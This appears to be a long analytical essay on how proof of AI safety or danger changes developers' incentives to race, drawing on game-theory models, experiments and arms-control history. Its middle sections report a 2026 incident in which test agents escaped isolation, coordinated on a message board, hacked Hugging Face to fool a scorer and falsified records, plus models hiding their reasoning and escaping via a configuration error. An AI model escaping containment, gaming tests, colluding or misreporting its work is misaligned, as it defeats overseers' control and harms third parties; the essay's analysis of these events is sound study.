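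### Position, restraint and safety

The warning against openness is about revealing a rival's *capability*. In both theoretical models, teams learn how strong their rival is, but they choose their safety levels at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's choice. With evidence of a rival's restraint, a team could respond to it.

The two evenly matched teams from the earlier example, with m at 4, show the difference. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one secretly lowers its safety level to 0.8, it wins 69 percent of the time and expects 0.55, while its careful rival expects 0.31. So both cut corners until each has a safety level of 0.5 and expects only 0.25. Knowing that they are evenly matched doesn't prevent this. But if each could see the other's precautions and respond in time, a team that cut corners would end up with 0.25 instead of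 0.5, so it would do better to stay careful.

In the human experiment, too, people responded more clearly to what their rival had just done than to its position in the race. This is encouraging if rivals can see each other being careful, but worrying if they see each other being careless.

A rival's safety is also separate from its speed, since a developer can move slowly and still build a dangerous system. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival and s is the chance that the rival's AI works. If e is 0.5, losing is worth 0.45 when the AI is 90 percent likely to work and 0.1 when it is 20 percent likely. Evidence of the rival's safety would make losing less frightening, except to a team with complete enmity (e = 1), which gets nothing from losing either way.

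Agreements can also make knowledge of capability less dangerous. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge that the winner will give a share of its profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and one of two firms knows that it leads by 0.3. Without a pledge, it chooses a safety level of one third and expects a payoff of 0.33. Now suppose both firms promise 80 percent of the prize to causes that they value at three quarters as much as keeping the money. Losing is now so much less bad for the leader that it can choose complete safety, and its expected payoff rises to 0.8. The follower's rises from 0.03 to 0.62. Only a leader far enough ahead to be completely or almost completely safe without the pledge would want to refuse it. Bova and colleagues therefore find that firms rarely want to leave such an agreement after learning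 each other's capabilities, but they assume that the winner would keep its promise.

Inspection could show rivals how a developer is behaving without fully revealing its position in the race. An embedded evaluator might need to see a developer's progress to confirm that it was keeping to an agreed pace, but the evaluator could tell rivals only whether the developer had done so. Rivals would then learn what they needed for mutual restraint without learning exactly how close the race was. Keeping everything hidden would avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe, but they acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

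## Would proof that a system is safe slow the race or speed it up?

Proof that AI systems are safe would remove one reason to race, the fear that a rival's system will cause a catastrophe. It would also remove the main reason to hold back, the danger of fast development. In most models of the race, developers already racing keep racing but do less harm, while developers that were holding back may start to race.

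Suppose two developers are already racing. As in the earlier example, each estimates the harm from its own system at *a* = 2 and the harm from its rival's at *b* = 10. Each then proves to the other that the harm from its own system is really 2.

| Own expected payoff (a = 2) | Rival restrains | Rival races, before proof (b = 10) | Rival races, after proof (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 5 | −6 | 0.4 |
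| **Race** | 6.4 | −1 | 3 |

Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, but each developer now gets 3 instead of −1. The proof weakens the motive to race, but the prize is as attractive as before.

In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. In the paper's model, safety work lowers the risk only moderately. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, raising every laboratory's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power cuts the chance to 54 percent.

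Proof that a rival's system is safe can slow a developer that is very worried about its own. Suppose the developer estimates the harm from its own system at 8, and its rival is racing. If it thinks the harm from the rival's system is 10, it races too, because its expected payoff is −4 from racing and −6 from holding back. If it learns that the rival's figure is only 2, it holds back, because its expected payoff is now 0.4 from holding back and 0 from racing. The safer developer then usually wins, and the expected harm falls from 5 to 1.6. But few developers are likely to think their own systems are so dangerous, and Anthropic assumed the opposite in its argument for dropping its pledge to pause.

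### When proof undoes restraint

Developers that are already holding back can end up worse off if a proof shows that racing is less harmful than they thought but still not perfectly safe. In the original example, two developers that trust each other stop holding back if they learn that the harm from racing is 3 rather than 5, and their payoffs fall from 5 to 2.

| Harm after the proof | Payoff if they had been restraining (5 each) | Payoff if they had been racing (0 each) |
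|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (still restraining) | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |

The damage is greatest just below a harm of 3.75, where restraint collapses and the race is still nearly as dangerous as before.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar pattern in a race between two states. Each can deploy a risky technology now, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it has mastered the technology. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each such deployment carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on a safer course, in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead and both use the weaker version if they become even.

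The model's formulas put the overall risk of disaster at about 18 percent when the risk of each deployment is just below the lower of these figures, and at about 4 percent when it is above the higher one. A breakthrough that cut the risk of each deployment from 21 to 6 percent would therefore *raise* the overall risk from about 4 to about 6 percent. States with higher enmity deploy their most powerful versions even at greater risk, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

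Tan's formula for deploying first, with the earlier numbers (a prize of 3, a disaster of 20 and a cost of 1), implies that neither player wants to deploy first if AI has less than a 33 percent chance of working safely. If the chance is between 33 and 91 percent, each hurries to deploy, and both end up worse off than if AI were too dangerous to use and nobody deployed it.

These sudden reversals may exaggerate the problem, because the players have only a few options and switch between them all at once. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model, developed with the political scientist Robert Trager, in which companies choose from a continuous range of safety and performance. They respond to a safety breakthrough by taking more risk, as people may do when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets. Competition can cancel the whole benefit, leaving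 deployed systems as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk possible but highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements help most when companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they then have little room to trade the extra safety for performance.

Something similar happened during the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his colleague Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. The physicists later found that Teller's calculations were flawed, and they tested a bomb in 1945 although some worry remained. Better calculations weakened one reason to stop without reducing the fear that Germany would build a working bomb.

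### Why faster safety research has the opposite effect

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, good news about safety can encourage or discourage racing, depending on the kind of news. The firms have more reason to race if getting ahead of safety research becomes less dangerous, but more reason to pace themselves if safety research speeds up.

A pacing firm moves only as fast as safety research does, so faster research lets it grow faster and leaves it less to gain by racing. Faster research also makes racing safer, because a racing firm takes longer to get far ahead of the research. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster research never increases the overall incentive to race, provided that each further step ahead of safety research adds no more hazard than the step before.

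The earlier example, with a constant hazard, shows the difference. Safety research advances at a speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed.

| Hazard | Speed of safety research (g) | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.435 | 0.345 | Pacing only |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.435 | 0.417 | Racing and pacing |

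Cutting the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 makes restraint impossible to sustain, but faster safety research makes it possible again. But if the hazard rises gently in proportion to how far the leader is above the safety threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

In the model, proof about one system has a different effect from proof about a method of building systems. Proof that one new system is safe raises the safety threshold once. If the threshold rises by 0.1 units of capability and g is 0.5, the firms can race without risk for 0.2 units of time, after which their incentives are the same as before. A method that makes each successor safe more quickly raises g, so careful firms can sustain faster growth.

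Proof that one system is safe would do little to reassure a rival worried about the next one. Proof that a development method produces safe systems would cover the next system only if the developer kept using the method, so the rival would need evidence of that too. The method might also work for systems built in a hurry. It would then make racing less dangerous as well as speed up careful development, and the net effect could be to slow the race or speed it up.

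### What safety costs

A developer that knows how to build a safe system may still not build it, because the safe way is slower. The *safety tax* is the extra time and resources needed to deploy a system that shares human values instead of an equally capable one that does not. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). They use a number, θ (theta), to describe how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

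Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. If a developer quadruples the computing power for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent when the tax θ is 0.5 but fall by half when θ is 2. When the tax is high, the effort that made one system safe may not be enough for its successor.

θ can even be negative, when only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. If the tax is low, developers keep their systems safe even when they are evenly matched. If it is high, close rivals cut corners.

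Lowering the tax can lead developers to hold back instead of racing. In the first worked example, a careful developer wins only 20 percent of the time against a racer. Suppose better methods raise that chance, while the harm from racing stays at 5.

| Careful developer's chance against a racer | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 67 percent |
| 30 percent | 25 percent |
| 40 percent | None needed: restraint is always best |

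In the last case, each developer does best to be careful even if it is sure its rival is racing. Safety research that makes careful development faster may therefore do more to encourage restraint than proof that existing systems are safe.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

A developer that discovers a cheap safety method could give it to its rivals, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that this can backfire if they have been avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology. Its example is fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had held back from fielding for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. They might go ahead if the weapons became somewhat safer, even if they were still dangerous. It may be better to share such research only once it has reduced the risk substantially, or to work on the safety of a weaker version that states could use instead.

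Safety methods could also be part of a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard gives up its own research. The discoveries can include ways of operating the technology safely. The laggard can use them without risking an accident because the leader has already tested them. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The deal is based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology.

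The trade may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard has to be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, it poses so little threat that the leader would stop sharing.

Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing succeeds. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this will not agree to the deal. Sharing avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. It can even work when the leader cannot see what the laggard is doing, because secret research is costly and an accident would expose it.

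In this model, the race slows because developers exchange knowledge for restraint. They do not invest in safety, so the model cannot show whether safety methods alone would be valuable enough to trade. A developer that had already published its methods would also have nothing to withhold from a rival that cheated.

Sharing advances in *capability* would change the race more directly. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real laboratories fall well short of this because they delay publication and keep some research private.

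### A rival's obedient system

A system can be safe in the sense that it does what its developers intend and still frighten a rival that distrusts those intentions. This distrust can make proof of safety much less valuable. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, and holds back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China will too.

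Suppose both countries now prove that they can control their systems. The United States fears a Chinese system as much as before, because it thinks a controlled Chinese system would be as bad as an uncontrolled one. But the risk from its own system has fallen from 10 percent to zero. If it cares only about survival, it will build its system unless it is completely certain that China will not build one.

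Proof that a rival's AI is safe could increase a team's fear of losing if the team thought the rival's victory was worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this case by capping enmity at 1, so proof of a rival's safety never makes losing worse. With an enmity of 1.5, their formula would put the value of losing at −0.1 when the rival's AI was 20 percent likely to be safe and −0.45 when it was 90 percent likely.

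Two of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe, a pre-emptive attack and a coup, do not require an accident. Proof that a project would work could give a rival more reason to attack it. They suggest that, to guard against a coup, a superintelligence might need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Proof that a system had such principles might reassure a rival more than proof that it was obedient, as long as its owner could not remove the principles later.

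If safety were perfect and losing meant only missing the prize, a race would do the developers little harm. In the worked example, each developer gets 5 from a race when the harm is 0, the same as from mutual restraint. The race would still be a problem if the winner could dominate everyone else, or if AI advanced faster than governments could prepare for it. Fudenberg and Koh include institutional preparedness in their safety threshold, and a proof about an AI system does not make institutions better prepared.

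Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage is as good a reason to cooperate as to race. But a country with that fear would need evidence that its rival was not building a system that could provide such an advantage. Proof that the rival had the system under control would only confirm the threat.

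## Would proof of danger change incentives more than proof of safety?

Proof that AI systems are dangerous can persuade a developer to hold back, while proof of safety rarely does. In the first worked example, doubling the harm from 5 to 10 cuts the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/6, and a high enough harm removes the need for trust. Greater danger also makes restraint easier when there are more rivals. With five independent rivals, any one of which could ruin the benefit of restraint, doubling the harm lowers how likely each must be to restrain from 92 percent to about 70 percent.

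These figures assume that both developers think worse of both systems. But evidence of danger usually comes from one developer's system, and other developers have to decide whether it applies to theirs. Suppose a developer initially expects a harm of 5 from whichever system wins a race.

| What the developer learns | Own harm a | Rival's harm b | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 5 | 67 percent |
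| Both systems are more dangerous | 10 | 10 | 17 percent |
| Only its own system is more dangerous | 10 | 5 | None needed |
| Only its rival's system is more dangerous | 5 | 10 | 78 percent |

To slow down, a developer needs more trust in its rival if only the rival's system looks more dangerous, but none if only its own does. The same frightening demonstration can therefore make one developer more willing to slow down and the other less willing.

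A developer must also consider what its rival knows. Suppose it learns that the harm is 10, and its rival will race unless the rival has learned this too. The developer should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the rival has seen the evidence, believes it and will hold back too. If it learned that the harm was only 6, that chance would have to be at least one half. Very alarming evidence can therefore persuade developers to hold back with less publicity than mildly worrying evidence would need. A scare that both sides live through, such as the Cuban missile crisis, comes much closer to common knowledge than a discovery one company keeps to itself.

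### Knowing where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested Barrett's theory about uncertain thresholds on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Each member received 5 cents for every chip the group contributed, but lost about €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

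Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If everybody gave 15, each student spent €6 and avoided the loss. A student who gave nothing while the others gave 15 would save the €6 but lose €15 along with everyone else. Contributing was therefore worthwhile as long as the others contributed, which made this an assurance game.

Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel picked the exact number after they had contributed. Each chip above 100 then cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student. With the 5-cent return added, each expensive chip earned its buyer 20 cents and the whole group €2. The group did best if its members contributed all 200 chips, but each student earned the most by leaving the expense to the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

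| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold promised slightly more than the others but gave about half as much. Not knowing the size of the loss did no damage. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one student gave far less than promised.

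Cooperation returns only when the uncertainty is very small. With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips or narrower. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 20 chips or wider, but 40 percent of groups did when it was 10 chips.

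AI developers are more likely to get a warning partway through a race than to know the threshold from the start. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) studied that situation with 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each group tried to save enough money to avoid a heavy loss, knowing only that the amount it needed was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the second, more precise warning increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent the loss.

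An AI incident can show that a disaster would be serious without showing how capable a system must be to cause one. Amodei did try to estimate when the danger would arrive, writing in September 2026 that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The longer estimate is twice the shorter one, and other developers may not accept either.

AI developers do have two advantages over the students. They can see at least some of what their rivals are doing and respond, while the students in Magdeburg chose only once. A leading developer might also cross the threshold by itself, so it can't assume, as a member of a group of ten might, that its restraint makes little difference. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Evidence that a dangerous level exists may therefore help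 a little even if nobody knows where it is.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gave developers an unusually vivid demonstration of danger. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than its products have. It ran many copies of the models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

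OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at the company. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 percent of those already established on the board quickly joined in. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records the team examined. The attack was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not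 run the check that the agents were trying to fool.

This comes close to checkable evidence. Hugging Face, the victim, could confirm some of the story, since it had announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part. The investigators had more than a thousand unredacted records, but they relied heavily on AI models to analyse them, and they say such models are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

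OpenAI responded by delaying some of its training and devoting more computing power to monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company also quarantined the model behind most of the attack and added monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Smaller training runs and product work continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety.

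OpenAI acted without waiting for promises from its rivals, as a developer in the example does when it learns that its own system is dangerous. The incident also influenced at least one competitor. Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down, and wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He argued that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage.

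### What else changed that summer

The incident was only one reason for the new caution. OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that OpenAI had already committed in the framework to pause development at that level, and that it told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

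Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Axios dates Anthropic's call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism to 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Politics was also changing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes unpopular data centres, public alarm and legislators seeking votes before the midterm elections, and suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

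The incident therefore only partly explains what company leaders said in September. It better explains OpenAI's first steps. The company halted its riskiest research runs immediately after discovering the attack, before it reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August.

### Whose failure was it?

A rival can blame the incident on OpenAI's carelessness and cite OpenAI's own account as evidence. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' message board in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its products could make this kind of behaviour more than a hundred times rarer, and that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before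 the agents got into Hugging Face.

In the example, a rival that takes this view raises its estimate of OpenAI's harm but not of its own, so its trust threshold rises from 67 to 78 percent. If it can see that OpenAI has stopped, a rival that estimates its own harm at 5 will still stop, but one that estimates it at 3 will use the opportunity to get ahead.

But other developers soon had evidence about their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic said after OpenAI's disclosure that its models had also breached real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds similar reports from Meta, and 19 unauthorised actions that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, most of which involved an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *After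 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies. A public failure may be most useful for prompting other developers to check their own records.

People also disagree about what the evidence means. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* complains that a prominent faction sees the incident only as a set of engineering failures. The impossible tasks and missing monitors support that view, but its critics can cite the many agents that joined an attack they had described as out of bounds, and OpenAI's finding that complex cheating became more common during training and that training then reinforced it. If bad engineering was the problem, better engineering will reduce the harm, but if training itself produces such behaviour, the harm will probably grow as the models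 become more capable.

### Repairs and weapons

Even people who took the danger seriously can stop worrying after a repair. Developers who believe that new defences have cut the harm from 10 to 3 are back in a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not the defences work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that reliable containment will probably take years to build, while AI's abilities are advancing much faster.

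OpenAI's experience that autumn gives them some support. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company strengthened its defences and had its strongest models attack them. The second pause suggests that OpenAI still took the danger seriously after the initial news coverage had faded, but both pauses lasted only until the company itself was satisfied.

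Proof that an AI system is dangerous can also show that it is powerful. Agents that can break into other companies' networks would interest any intelligence agency. In the worked example, the trust threshold depends on the ratio of prize to harm. If evidence doubles both the estimated harm, from 5 to 10, and the estimated prize, from 10 to 20, the threshold stays at 2/3. If it doubles the estimated harm but triples the estimated prize, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

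The effect on incentives depends on what kind of danger the evidence reveals. Proof that a model is a powerful weapon in its owner's hands mostly raises the expected benefit of having one, which gives rivals a reason to want one too. Proof that the owner can't control the model raises the expected harm. The Hugging Face incident provided both kinds of proof, but the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which makes such a weapon much less tempting.

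### Would catching an escape stop a developer?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* restates the argument. Even a responsible developer might keep using such a model if it would help reduce a greater danger from other companies' AI. This is the same reasoning as Tan's "saviour premium". A less responsible developer might carry on without a good reason.

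The events of 2026 partly support his view. OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible for the attack, and its own researchers could no longer use it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, stayed in use although agents running it had also taken part. The METR team used it to analyse the incident. OpenAI could reply that customers use the model with safeguards that the test lacked.

The case is also milder than the one Shlegeris had in mind. The agents broke out to cheat on a test, and the investigators did not find that they were trying to escape from OpenAI permanently. A model caught trying to do so might alarm its developer more, but by then the developer might also depend on it more for revenue and research. In 2026, evidence of misbehaviour led OpenAI to withdraw one research model and delay others, but the company kept developing more capable ones.

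### Alarm that stays inside a company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

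This raised alarm without creating common knowledge of the danger. Readers learned that people at both companies were frightened, but readers couldn't examine the tests that had caused the fear. An employee's fear also doesn't show how much harm the executives expect, which determines whether a company races.

The article may still have made a difference. If the harm is 10, an executive at one company needs to see only a one-in-six chance that the other company has reached the same conclusion and will act on it. Two dozen worried insiders could plausibly raise the executive's estimate that high. They would do less to reassure an American company about its Chinese rivals, since Berkowitz had found no similar change of opinion in China in September.

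A rival could also read the article as a measure of how far behind it was. Mills reports that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had been used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The article's claims about what the models could do are easier to check than its claims about why they are hard to control, because anyone with enough training can check a proof.

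Some insiders would keep future models inside the companies instead of releasing them. That might protect the public from misuse, but it would also hide evidence of both danger and progress from rivals. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Danger may become harder to demonstrate anyway. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR team's investigators warned that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

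### Weighing the two kinds of proof

Proof changes what developers believe about a system without changing how dangerous it is. This favours proof of danger in the worked example, where two developers think the harm is 5 and then learn its true value.

| True harm | Each developer's trust in its rival | Result before the proof | Result after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 percent | Both race and get −5 | Both restrain and get 5 |
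| 3 | 50 percent | Both race and get 2 | Both race and get 2 |
| 3 | 90 percent | Both restrain and get 5 | Both race and get 2 |

Proof of danger gets developers out of a race that is worse than they realised, while proof of safety leaves them no better off. However, the example leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. If these were worth an extra 4 to each developer, each would get 6 from racing at a harm of 3 and only 5 from restraint, so they would be right to speed up.

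Danger is also easier to prove than safety. One well-documented failure shows that a system can cause harm, while proof of safety has to cover every situation the system might meet. In six days, the METR team established much of what the agents had done, but it did not try to judge whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent a recurrence. Each developer can also check its own models for the same fault without asking a rival for access, and a developer's view of its own system matters most when it decides whether to slow down.

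A claim of danger without proof deserves little more trust than a claim of safety. If the true harm is 3 and both developers wrongly believe it is 10, both hold back and get 5 instead of 2. A developer can therefore gain by exaggerating the general danger of AI, and can gain even more if it plans to race while the others hold back. Berkowitz quotes David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, who said that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, their appeals would look like a bid for regulations that suited them. A developer's admission of its own failure is more convincing because it invites lawsuits and drives away customers, and records that outsiders can examine are even more convincing.

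Proof of danger gives a developer a reason to slow down only if it shows that haste is what makes AI dangerous. The harms of fast and careful development affect the trust threshold only through the gap between them, so evidence that raises both harms by 5 leaves the threshold at 2/3. Evidence that AI is dangerous however carefully people build it is a reason to stop altogether, but it gives a developer that won't stop no reason to go slowly. Proof of safety can help by showing that careful development is safe.

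## Has verification made rival states hold back weapons?

Verification has rarely made rival states want to hold back weapons, but it has helped them do so when they already wanted to. Politics determined whether and when rivals reached a treaty, and the weapons it covered depended mostly on what each side could check.

Usually there was no verification. States have nearly always armed without agreed limits, although arming is expensive and leaves two rivals little better off if both do it. An obvious explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. The paper tries to explain why states so seldom do this.

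### When inspection helps an attacker

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is able to arm and a rival wants to prevent it. The rival can rely on its own spies and satellites, or the state can open itself to inspection. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the state's defences that the rival does better by attacking, or by arming itself, than by keeping the deal.

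These requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 4 units of value by cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 40 percent. The inspecting state gets 5 from the deal. Attacking would be worth 3 without inspections, plus 0.04 for every percentage point of detection, because inspectors who see more weapons sites also learn more about how to hit them. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of detection passes 50 percent, so it must be between 40 and 50 percent for the deal to work. If each percentage point of detection added twice as much to the value of attacking, the upper limit would drop to 25 percent and no deal would work.

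Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They show that without it, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and even if inspections are imperfect. The trade-off is worst for weapons kept near other secrets and for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, which inspectors have to look for in more places. A ban on nuclear weapons also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none.

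### Battleships, bombers and palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one before long. The naval treaties signed in Washington and London therefore needed no inspections. They held back competition in these ships until the mid-1930s.

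However, a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, and only inspectors could tell which it was making. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War, and even the French admitted that the inspections had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors itself, because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

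Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had to show after the 1991 Gulf War that it had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that guarded him, which had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

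Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This is hard to know, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races they studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the arming better inspections could have prevented.

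### The test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The line between banned and permitted tests followed what each side could detect from a distance. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1958 conference at which Western and Soviet experts concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

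The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how many inspections to allow. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans asked for 20 in 1960 and the Soviets offered three; by November 1961 the Soviets offered none; and in February 1963 the Americans asked for seven, while the Soviets would consider two or three. A misunderstanding made the dispute worse, because the Soviets believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Dean explained that no interpreter had been present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

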